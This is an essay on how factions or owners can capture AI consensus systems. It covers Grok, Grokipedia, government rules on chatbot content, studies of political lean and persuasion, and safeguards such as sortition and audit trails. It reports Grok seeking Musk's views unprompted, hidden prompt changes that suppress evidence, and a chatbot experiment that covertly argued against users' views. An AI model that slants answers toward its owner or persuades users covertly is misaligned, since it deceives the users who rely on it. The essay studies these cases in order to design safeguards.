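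Because xAI had published Grok's prompt, outsiders could follow the next change. In early July xAI added instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised. It said that a change to code upstream of the bot, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo the tone of extremist posts. If that explanation is right, outsiders could not learn all of Grok's instructions from the published prompt, because other code could add to them.

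A few days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up what Musk had written on the subject. Nothing in the visible prompt instructed it to do this. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk thought because it identified xAI as its maker. Grok could therefore follow its owner's politics without being instructed to, and an auditor looking for such an instruction would not have found one.

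The clearest case of an owner correcting an answer is Musk's public correction of Grok. On 10 July a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named polarisation driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

The New York Times then ran 41 political questions from a survey organisation through Grok under successive published prompts. The instructions clearly affected the answers, but imprecisely. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues.

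A newspaper owner who sets an editorial line isn't capturing the newspaper, and Musk has been open about wanting Grok to be less "woke". "Capture" fits better to the extent that people treat Grok as neutral, which xAI encourages by advertising it as truth-seeking. Carpenter and Moss would also ask what the public lost. A critic would struggle to identify a loss in the birth-rate case, since the biggest threat to Western civilisation is a matter of opinion. The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is a much easier case, because it hid relevant evidence from people who had asked a factual question.

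### Grok as a fact-checker

Between March and September 2025, 447,083 posts on X tagged Grok to request a fact-check of another post, according to research reported by Indicator. Counting other ways of asking, people made almost 1.4 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answers on X.

The researchers, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, also compared the two bots with professional fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's about 55 per cent of the time and Perplexity's about 58 per cent, while the fact-checkers matched one another only 64 per cent of the time. A version of Grok that developers pay to use agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot that answers on X, so a bot's verdicts can depend on its setup as well as on the model.

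Both bots rated posts by Republicans as false more often than posts by Democrats. If Musk was trying to turn Grok into a partisan fact-checker, he hadn't succeeded by September 2025.

Other audits found that Grok was simply unreliable. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, studied about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated video of a bombed airport, sometimes within minutes. In March 2025, the Tow Center asked eight AI search tools to identify the sources of news article excerpts, and Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong. xAI has since replaced these models, so the error rates are out of date. The inconsistency is still a problem for auditors, because one slanted answer from a system that contradicts itself by accident is weak evidence about its owner.

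### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia with about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted. Musk had called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". Grokipedia's readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. xAI controlled the articles from the first day, whereas the group that ran Croatian Wikipedia had to win administrator elections and drive out objectors for years to gain that control.

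Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis compared the site with English Wikipedia soon after the launch. Many of the site's articles were close copies that credited Wikipedia. The others were about three times as likely as Wikipedia's to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and thirteen times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. These citations clustered in articles on elected officials and controversial topics.

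People who share Musk's view of Wikipedia will object that this judges Grokipedia by its rival's standards. That objection is partly fair for right-wing newspapers that Wikipedia's editors distrust, but not for Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum that Grokipedia cited 42 times.

The effects can spread beyond xAI's own products. In January 2026 the Guardian found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia in some answers, including some on Iranian politics. Someone who checked Grok's answers against ChatGPT's might therefore have been comparing two answers drawn from the same source.

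### The American order on "woke AI"

Governments can also control a system through its operator, by offering the operator money, requiring a licence or applying pressure. President Trump used government spending. On 23 July 2025 he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must seek the truth, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

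Trump said he wanted to protect accuracy, and he had a real example. In 2024 Google's image generator depicted Vikings, popes and American founders as racially diverse, because Google had tuned it to favour diversity without checking whether that made sense.

The order binds federal agencies, not companies, and it acknowledges that government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Under guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025, contracts for language models must include the two principles, and vendors must give agencies basic documentation, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts and the results of bias tests. The office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and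 have to pay for removing its model. Congress hasn't written the principles into law, so another president could revoke them without its approval.

The main objection to the order is that it isn't itself neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts a model should not incorporate. Social scientists disagree about how much some of these concepts explain, but that is a dispute about evidence, which an official awarding a contract is badly placed to settle. Companies may also find it cheaper to give everyone the model that satisfies the government than to maintain two. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes the order as an effort to turn language models into "political-cultural chokepoints".

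The rule on intentional slant is sensible in itself, and the disclosure requirements would help auditors of any political persuasion, but the rule's value depends on whether officials apply it to their allies. In August 2025, advocacy groups including Public Citizen argued that Grok failed the order's own test. The following month, the government's purchasing agency agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. This wasn't an encouraging start, though it broke no rule because the guidance didn't exist yet.

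### China's content rules

In China, chatbots must meet rules on political content to be offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. They also ban discrimination and false information, and the government's stated aims include healthy development of the technology as well as national security. The rules don't cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

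They have full legal force. A service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A technical standard from February 2024 spells out what assessors look for, and it covers several of the levers in the table:

- **Training data.** A developer must reject a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and at least 96 per cent of a manual sample of the training data must be acceptable.
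- **Answers.** At least 90 per cent of answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a list it should.

A model that avoided politics altogether would fail the last requirement. The model has to answer ordinary questions about China's government and culture while avoiding forbidden ones.

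Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3 per cent. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but they get no such warning when a model presents the government's position as what everyone thinks. That is the more serious objection to the rules. China's government would reply, correctly, that every country limits what AI may say and that it publishes its own limits. But Chinese citizens can't challenge these limits in an independent court or vote out the people who set them.

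### Pressure on platforms under Biden

From early 2021, Biden White House officials, the surgeon general's office and the CDC pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. They said their aim was to save lives. Their requests had no legal force, and the platforms refused many of them. But some requests were angry, and officials also talked publicly about reforming the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, so companies could easily have felt threatened.

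Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, arguing that officials had censored speech through the companies. A district judge and then an appeals court largely agreed with them. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three.

People on both sides have misread this ruling. The court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to seek an order against the officials, because they hadn't shown that a particular official's pressure had caused a platform to restrict their posts, or was likely to do so again. It didn't hold that the officials had acted lawfully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had often begun before the officials contacted them. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that one plaintiff, who ran health groups on Facebook, had shown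 enough to establish standing, and that the pressure was unconstitutional.

A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the same court had ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. That rule is hard to enforce when the pressure is informal. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2024 that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over COVID posts, including satire. He said the pressure was wrong, but that the decisions about removing posts had been Meta's own.

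The standing problem would be worse with a chatbot. A user whose post disappears knows that it existed. But if an official persuaded a company to add a line to a system prompt, no individual user could point to anything they had lost, so there might be no plaintiff.

### Whether models share their makers' politics

A model can also pick up a slant from the people and texts that shaped it, even without direct orders. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe about 4,000 political figures, without mentioning politics. They then asked each model whether its own description was positive or negative.

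The same model tended to judge public figures more favourably in Chinese than in English if they fitted the Chinese government's outlook. When answering in English, models from Western companies judged advocates of liberal values more favourably than other models did. A few odd answers are unlikely to have produced the pattern, because the models judged thousands of figures.

The title claims more than the study's design can show. A Chinese model differs from an American one in its training text, legal obligations and intended customers, as well as in its creators' beliefs. The study found that models resemble the places they come from, but this does not show that a company put its politics into a product.

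### State media in the training data

A government can influence models abroad without contacting their makers, by filling the web with its own material. Hannah Waight and colleagues investigated whether Chinese state media had this effect in a series of linked studies. In a large open training set, 1.6 per cent or so of the Chinese-language documents overlapped with state-coordinated news, about forty times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from this material, which suggests that they had trained on it.

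The researchers then gave an open model extra training on state media. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable, and the shift was larger than after training on other Chinese text. This comparison separates the effect of propaganda from the effects of language and culture, which Buyl and colleagues could not do. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Chinese politics when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers can't show how much of that gap state media caused, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those models trained on.

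Chinese newspapers were on the web long before anyone trained a chatbot, so much of this influence may be accidental. The evidence on deliberate attempts is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes huge quantities of Russian propaganda and has few human readers. The chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. Researchers later tested four chatbots and reported in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site.

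Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose stories the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts assumed they were true or asked for an article arguing for them. The other team concluded that chatbots mostly cited Pravda when hardly any better sources discussed the subject. If so, the remedy is more good reporting on obscure claims, and propagandists would get the best results by inventing stories too minor for journalists to debunk.

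### Whether models lean left

Some evidence supports the complaint behind Trump's order. David Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots eleven political questionnaires, ten times each, and most of the answers were left of centre. Five models that had been trained only to continue text, and not yet to be helpful, scored close to the centre. The lean therefore seems to come from the later training, but those five models often gave incoherent answers, which would also push their scores towards the centre. Rozado also moved a model to the left or right with a modest amount of further training, which means an operator could do the same.

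Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure a model's political lean. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option, and that small changes in wording could also change the answers. People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so a lean that appears only when a model has to pick an option would have little effect on users.

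Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked just over 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, collecting about 180,000 judgements. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats also perceived this slant, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

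This is the most convincing evidence that users perceive a left lean, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong. If the facts on some question favour one party, an accurate answer will look slanted to the other. If a company trained its model until nobody perceived any slant, the result would be close to a bridging algorithm, and would similarly tend to leave out whatever one side dislikes.

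Companies have begun to publish their own measurements of political bias. In November 2025 Anthropic compared how models handled 1,350 pairs of requests for the same help, one from each political side. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the grading, although it didn't give itself the highest score. Equal treatment is easier to define than neutrality, but a model that defended a true claim and a false one equally well would get full marks.

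Someone still has to decide what counts as a neutral answer. OpenAI once invited proposals for democratic processes to settle such questions, including how a model should represent disputed views. Programmable Mutter points out that the results would not be binding, and that the exercise left out subjects central to the company's business, such as who decides when to release a new model.

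## What a declared consensus does to belief and legitimacy

Capturing a consensus system is worth the effort only if its verdicts change what people believe or what officials do. Most of the evidence on belief comes from experiments in which researchers truthfully told people how many scientists agree on a claim.

### What people do with news of a consensus

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Beforehand, participants underestimated the figure by about 12 percentage points on average.

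The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The last column shows the percentage of the comparison group that scored lower than the average reader of the message. If the message had no effect, this figure would be 50 per cent.

| Outcome | Effect | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
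| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People readily changed their minds about what scientists think, but changed their own views very little and their views on policy hardly at all. Two earlier meta-analyses of experiments found much the same, with effects of about 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on people's own views. On vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that a message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 points, but found no evidence that this made people more supportive of vaccination.

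The climate message worked better on people who had not heard it before and on those whose estimates were furthest from the correct figure. The latter group included many people on the political right and many who distrusted climate scientists. So a consensus claim can change what opponents believe, at least about other people's views.

But consensus systems mostly report what a public thinks, and the evidence on that kind of message is more mixed. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* cites a finding that Americans were more willing to support climate policies when they thought most Americans believed in climate change. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes a German experiment in which people who learned how many others supported climate action still remembered it two weeks later, but did not change their own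 beliefs, policy preferences or plans. At first they thought climate policies were more feasible, but this effect faded. Most Germans already supported climate action, which left less room for change.

A faction may not need to change anyone's own opinion of a policy. A minister who believes that voters hate the policy may drop it, and a false verdict could create that belief. The experiments don't show how well a false verdict would work, because their messages were true.

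### Silence among people who feel outnumbered

A false picture of public opinion can also change who speaks. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a "spiral of silence," in which people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, their view then looks rarer than it is, and more of them keep quiet.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and got 439 responses. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time, and they were half as likely to post as those who thought most members agreed with them. They were also less likely to upvote posts expressing minority opinions, which suggests a system based on ratings would underrepresent those opinions too. In Reddit's largest American politics forum, 74.4 per cent of the shared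 content was liberal, but only 58.6 per cent of active members were.

These are people's own accounts of what they do, and those who feel outnumbered may also be less sure of their opinions. The effect is small across a much larger body of research. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.10 between feeling supported and speaking up. The correlation was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them personally.

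### When the source is an AI

In experiments, AI has usually argued for a position rather than reported what the public thinks. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed health topics. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in that direction. Summaries that stressed harms also changed support for policies, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it.

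In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents in a group chat. When all three agents disagreed with the participant on a question of fact, people changed their minds faster and further than when only one did. The agents had less effect on questions of value. In another version, the agents adopted the opposing view one at a time, and participants grew more confident late in the discussion. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like mounting evidence, even if nobody has added any.

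Some participants suspected the agents of working together and held their original opinions more firmly. If readers suspected a consensus system in the same way, a faction that captured it might strengthen the views it wanted to weaken.

People can also go along with a result they don't like. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents had to settle on a shared description. When AI agents made up a large part of the group, people were most willing to adopt the AI's wording but least satisfied with the result. A system that measured only convergence would have counted these groups as successes.

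### A limit on covert persuasion

One large field experiment is a reason not to exaggerate what a captured chatbot could do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three American states used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

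This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which would shift a vote on the policy by about 1 percentage point. The margin of error includes zero, so there may have been no effect. One conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. Those who did still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

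We can't tell from either result how persuasive a consensus claim would be. A note under a post doesn't have to wait for a conversation to reach its topic, because everyone who reads the post can see it. It also appears to have other people's approval, which a reader can't easily check. But most notes are a few sentences long, whereas people in the open conversation exchanged arguments with a chatbot that had been told to change their minds. It would be a mistake to dismiss consensus claims because of the 1-point result, or to expect a 21-point effect from them.

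### Four choices that can reverse a verdict

A faction that controls the rules can change what counts as public agreement while reporting every answer correctly. It can decide who belongs to the public, which division counts as disagreement, which sources are credible, and how much agreement is enough to declare a consensus.

Suppose the bridge city asks whether drivers should pay a toll to cross the bridge. A thousand residents answer, 500 from each bank, and 300 on each bank (60 per cent) say yes. The city's software treats the two banks as opposing camps and declares a consensus, for or against, if at least half of each camp gives the same answer. It therefore reports that the city agrees on a toll.

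The city also knows three other things about the answers:

- On each bank, 250 respondents drive across the bridge and 250 do not. Only 75 of the drivers support the toll, compared with 225 of the others.
- On each bank, 120 supporters gave the same main reason, a clean-air charity's estimate that a toll would cut traffic by a third.
- Another 300 people answered from villages outside the city. They all drive in from the north, and 30 of them support the toll.

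The table changes one rule at a time.

| What changes | New rule | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | North 60%, south 60% | The city agrees on a toll |
| Who belongs to the public | Count the villagers with the north bank | North 41%, south 60% | No consensus |
| Which division counts | Compare drivers with everyone else | Drivers 30%, others 90% | No consensus |
| Which sources are credible | Set aside answers that rely on the charity | North 47%, south 47% | The city agrees to reject a toll |
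| How much agreement is enough | Require two thirds of each camp | North 60%, south 60% | No consensus |

Three of the changes remove the consensus, and the one about sources reverses it, although nobody has changed or miscounted any answers. Without the answers that rely on the charity, 53 per cent of the remaining respondents on each bank oppose the toll, so the software, with its original threshold, declares a consensus against it.

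Each new rule can also be defended on reasonable grounds: the villagers would have to pay the toll, the real dispute is between drivers and everyone else, the charity may have campaigned for tolls, and many organisations require more than a simple majority for major changes. The original rules are just as easy to defend, so a critic can't point to the correct result and show that the city departed from it. That makes this kind of capture hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test. The best evidence would be about intent, such as a record showing that officials chose the rules after seeing the answers.

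Real operators have made all four kinds of choice. The EPA decided which scientists could sit on its panels, and X places raters on a single scale, where a religious minority can fail to show up as a separate group. xAI's chatbot had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and X applies an extra test to notes on selected topics. Only some of these choices clearly favoured anyone, but each could change a verdict without any fake accounts.

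### Whether consensus is worth wanting

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offered a standard for judging such choices. He held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after a discussion open to everyone, where people could speak freely and only the better argument carried weight. Real discussions fall short of this, but people can use the standard to criticise them. In the toll case, it suggests including the villagers, because they would have to pay. It also exposes a weakness of Community Notes, whose raters can approve or reject a note without answering one another's objections.

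Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, objected that no discussion could meet this standard even in principle, because somebody has to decide who takes part and which positions count as reasonable, and that is an exercise of power. Calling the result a consensus hides the people it excluded. Mouffe preferred agonistic politics, in which opponents keep fighting over policy but accept each other's right to do so. Drivers who lose a vote on the toll can campaign to reverse it, but if the city announces that everyone reasonable agrees, it tells them that they have no case.

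A follower of Habermas can reply that the remedy for exclusion is to include the people who were left out. Without some idea of a fair agreement, it is also hard to say why leaving them out was wrong. The toll example supports Mouffe in one respect, because the city had no neutral rules to fall back on. But some exclusions are much easier to justify than others. For example, officials discarded 90,000 automated responses on vaping that looked like people's answers, and few critics would want those counted.

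Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a related objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that research on AI and deliberation treats citizens as disinterested individuals, when people mostly act through parties, churches, unions and other lasting groups. Those who lose keep accepting the system because they can bargain again and might win next time.

One example is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. They took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. An AI system could have drafted a compromise in seconds, but the groups would not have spent those years dealing with one another.

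In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) base their case on the losers' right to know how a decision was made. People with opposing interests can live together under a majority vote partly because everyone, including the losers, can understand how it works. When a language model turns people's opinions into a consensus statement, the losers can't inspect the step that decided against them or be sure that nobody interfered with it. The incentive to interfere also grows with the importance of the decision.

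Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the successful experiments would carry over to real politics. Participants usually had little at stake in the questions they discussed, and the conditions were close to Habermas's ideal, so almost any method of making decisions would look good. The statements they approved may also have been vague enough to hide their disagreements.

The objection to hidden decisions applies less to Community Notes, since anyone can rerun its published formula. But few people could follow the calculation, so it still lacks the simplicity of a vote. Lazar and Manuali also accept that models could summarise public consultations, once researchers have better ways to test the summaries.

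Advocates of AI-aided deliberation reply that the alternative is usually less participation rather than better discussion. A citizens' assembly often has only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has suggested that AI could help many more people take part. The makers of the Habermas Machine can also point out that participants criticise the draft and vote on the final statement themselves.

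Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could help people accept decisions that went against them. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. A language model then predicted how strongly each person would support a proposal, and a display placed everyone on a scale from opposition to support. Participants could explore the display, hear recordings of others describing their experiences, and dispute their own predicted position. All 181 people in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

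The study by Fulay and colleagues is a good answer to the claim that AI can only make politics more remote. It answers Lazar and Manuali less well, because it measured whether people felt the process was legitimate, not whether they had good reason to. It also did not compare an honest display with a rigged one. If real voices and personal stories help people accept a fair defeat, they might also help them accept an unfair one, which is what an operator intent on capture would want. The case for using AI is therefore stronger when people can reject its statement than when an official can cite the statement as the people's decision.

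### How one verdict shapes the next

A consensus system can influence the evidence behind its own later verdicts. X uses past verdicts to help train the models that choose posts and write notes, and it drops raters who disagree with the final verdicts too often. Laprevotte proposes also judging new notes against published ones. These methods are sensible if the earlier verdicts were sound. But if a faction had distorted enough of them, the models would learn to write notes like those the faction favoured, and raters who had objected would lose influence.

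The loop can also run between companies. The Guardian found that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, which shows that slanted text can pass from one system to another. Experiments by Waight and colleagues with Chinese state media show that training on such text can change a model's answers. Neither the Guardian nor Waight and colleagues followed a single verdict from one system through training and into a new verdict.

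Even without any training, people keeping quiet could complete the loop. Suppose a chatbot wrongly announces that most of the bridge city wants a toll, and everyone believes it. The average correlation in the research on silence, 0.10, corresponds roughly to 55 per cent of supporters speaking up but only 45 per cent of opponents. Supporters would then outnumber opponents among the people who spoke if they made up more than 45 per cent of the city. At the stronger correlation of 0.34, about a third of the city would be enough. The chatbot's next summary would accurately report what people had said, and it would repeat the original mistake.

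This calculation assumes that feeling outnumbered causes the silence and that everyone believes the chatbot, so it probably overstates the danger. But it suggests that false verdicts are most likely to last on closely divided questions. If only a tenth of the city wanted a toll, opponents would still be most of those who spoke, even at the stronger correlation.

Language models can produce a similar pattern among themselves. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which AI agents were given different personas and shown earlier opinions, and the majority view came to dominate. When the agents had personas but saw no earlier opinions, their views stayed diverse. The agents had no fear of social isolation, which is the usual explanation for silence in people. If AI assistants read the previous summary before drafting people's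 consultation responses, the drafts might drift towards it in the same way.

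## Safeguards and what they cost

X's filters against fake accounts protect Community Notes only as long as X keeps them running. Institutional safeguards also limit the operator, by dividing control or letting outsiders check its use. All of them have drawbacks, and a determined faction could get around any one of them.

### Drawing participants by lot

When anyone may join a system, a faction can pack it with supporters or fake accounts. A lottery makes this harder, because only people the organisers invite can take part. Organisers usually write to a large random sample of residents, and everyone who agrees goes into a pool. A program then draws a panel that meets quotas, such as exactly 50 women on a panel of 100. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that Ireland held citizens' assemblies of this kind before it changed its constitution on same-sex marriage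 and abortion, and that Brussels and Paris have made theirs permanent.

The way panel members are drawn also affects how easily they can be bribed. Widely used programs give volunteers chances that are as equal as the quotas allow, but they choose among only a few possible panels. De Azevedo and Gölz wrote a program that gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This makes the members harder to predict, and so harder to bribe in advance. The program worked on 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried.

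Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to…?* (2026), a British blog post, argues that the expense of a full lottery makes it less feasible for many exercises. It adds that one person's insight can sometimes swing an argument, and that a lottery may well miss that person.

A lottery also can't make people accept an invitation. Suppose the bridge city invites 10,000 residents, 200 of whom belong to a group campaigning for closure. If all 200 accept but only 5 per cent of the other 9,800 do, the pool has 690 people. The group makes up 29 per cent of the pool but 2 per cent of the city, and could expect about seventeen seats on a panel of sixty. Quotas for age and sex wouldn't correct this. An open invitation with the same response rates would give the group the same share, so the lottery's real benefit is keeping out fake accounts and people recruited from outside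 the city.

Volunteers can lie about themselves as well. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes how volunteers can guarantee their selection by guessing which characteristics the program most needs and claiming to have them. Organisers can check an age or address fairly easily, but not a political leaning.

### Separate bodies for separate jobs

Pruitt and Kennedy could reshape expert panels quickly because each controlled the appointments. X has even more control over Community Notes, since it admits the raters, writes the rules and publishes the results. If a separate body did each of these three jobs, a faction would have to win over all three bodies to gain the same control. For example, the body that set the threshold for a note couldn't expel raters who objected to that threshold.

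Belgium's German-speaking community has had a partial version since 2019. A permanent council of citizens chooses the topics, separate assemblies drawn by lot deliberate on them, and the regional parliament has to respond.

Three bodies need three budgets, take longer to act and can blame one another for a bad result. They may also depend on the same software contractor. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that public institutions often lack the staff to evaluate such software and routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly. A faction could get around the separation by controlling a shared contractor, or whoever appoints and funds all three bodies.

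### Publishing the code, data, prompts and changes

Publication makes it harder for an operator to change a system secretly. If outsiders have the program, the ratings and a dated log of every change, they can recompute a verdict and find out which change altered it. X publishes much of this for Community Notes, and xAI publishes prompts for Grok.

An operator could still delete ratings before releasing the data. To make this riskier, the system could give each rater a receipt, a code that the rater can later look up in the published file. Every hour, the operator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single rating. Researchers have designed similar verifiable voting systems. Receipts help only if some raters check them, though a few hundred random checks would probably expose large-scale deletion.

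These safeguards require staff and computing power, and a company may have to reveal commercial secrets. The usual way to evade the safeguards is to put the decisive step in something unpublished, such as a trained model.

### Waiting periods and supermajorities

Nothing delayed Pruitt's rule on grant holders or the overnight change to Grok's prompt. A waiting period would give outsiders time to object to such changes, and a supermajority rule would stop a narrow majority from making them. American agencies already have to publish most new regulations at least thirty days before they take effect.

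Facebook tried a similar idea from 2009 to 2012, when it let users vote on some changes to its policies. The result bound the company only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In the last vote, about 88 per cent of nearly 670,000 voters opposed changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had a billion users by then, so about 300 million would have had to vote to make the result binding. The high threshold let the company go ahead with the changes despite the opposition.

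Both safeguards also slow down repairs. Attackers who find a flaw in the scoring formula can use it throughout a thirty-day waiting period. An operator can allow emergency changes that expire unless the normal process confirms them, but a faction could then declare an emergency. Supermajorities are worse because they protect bad rules as firmly as good ones. If the panel of sixty needed three quarters of its members to change a rule, sixteen could block any reform, and the campaigning group in the earlier example could expect seventeen seats. Waiting periods are therefore the better safeguard, since they can delay a repair but not prevent it.

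### Dissent and "no consensus"

A faction that controls a consensus text can make a divided public look united. Publishing dissent makes this harder, and many appeal courts publish dissenting opinions for similar reasons. An AI system would report support within each camp, let sizeable minorities state their reasons, and announce "no consensus" when it found none. Polis already does some of this, but X shows ordinary readers nothing when raters disagree.

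Reporting disagreement makes a verdict less useful to people who want a quick answer. It also helps factions that only need to create doubt. If X had put "contributors disagree" under the false claim about the Los Angeles vote count, readers might have concluded that the count was uncertain. A system that publishes disagreement about a factual claim should therefore show the official record or other evidence separately from the ratings. A faction could still present itself as a neglected minority, or split into several groups to be counted more than once, so the operator would need to publish a minimum size for groups whose dissent it reports.

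### A trail from summary to responses

Whoever writes the summary of a consultation can overstate a point or invent one. If each sentence linked to the responses behind it, a reader could count those responses and check their wording. British officials who use Consult can already open the original responses, but respondents also need a way to object when a summary misrepresents them. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* lists traceability and the right to contest a summary among its standards for AI-assisted listening.

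Such a trail is better at revealing unsupported sentences than omissions. In the earlier bridge example, every sentence in the summary could link to real responses even if the summary left out the wheelchair users' point about the clinic. To find the omission, the operator would also need to link each response to the sentence that represented it and show respondents those links.

Weinberg recommends letting participants correct summaries before decision-makers receive them. Dembrane, a Dutch company, does something like this at meetings. According to Consultation Guru, participants record their conversations on their phones, the software identifies themes, and people can challenge its interpretation while they are still in the room. The company says it has run almost 3,000 projects, but that figure doesn't measure how often people caught an error.

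Corrections would take a manageable amount of time in an honest consultation. If 1 per cent of 100,000 respondents asked for a correction and each request took five minutes, officials would need about 83 hours. But a faction could flood the process with false complaints. Publishing full responses could also identify people who described an illness or criticised their employer. Officials could publish redacted extracts instead, but they would then control what readers saw.

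### Several competing systems

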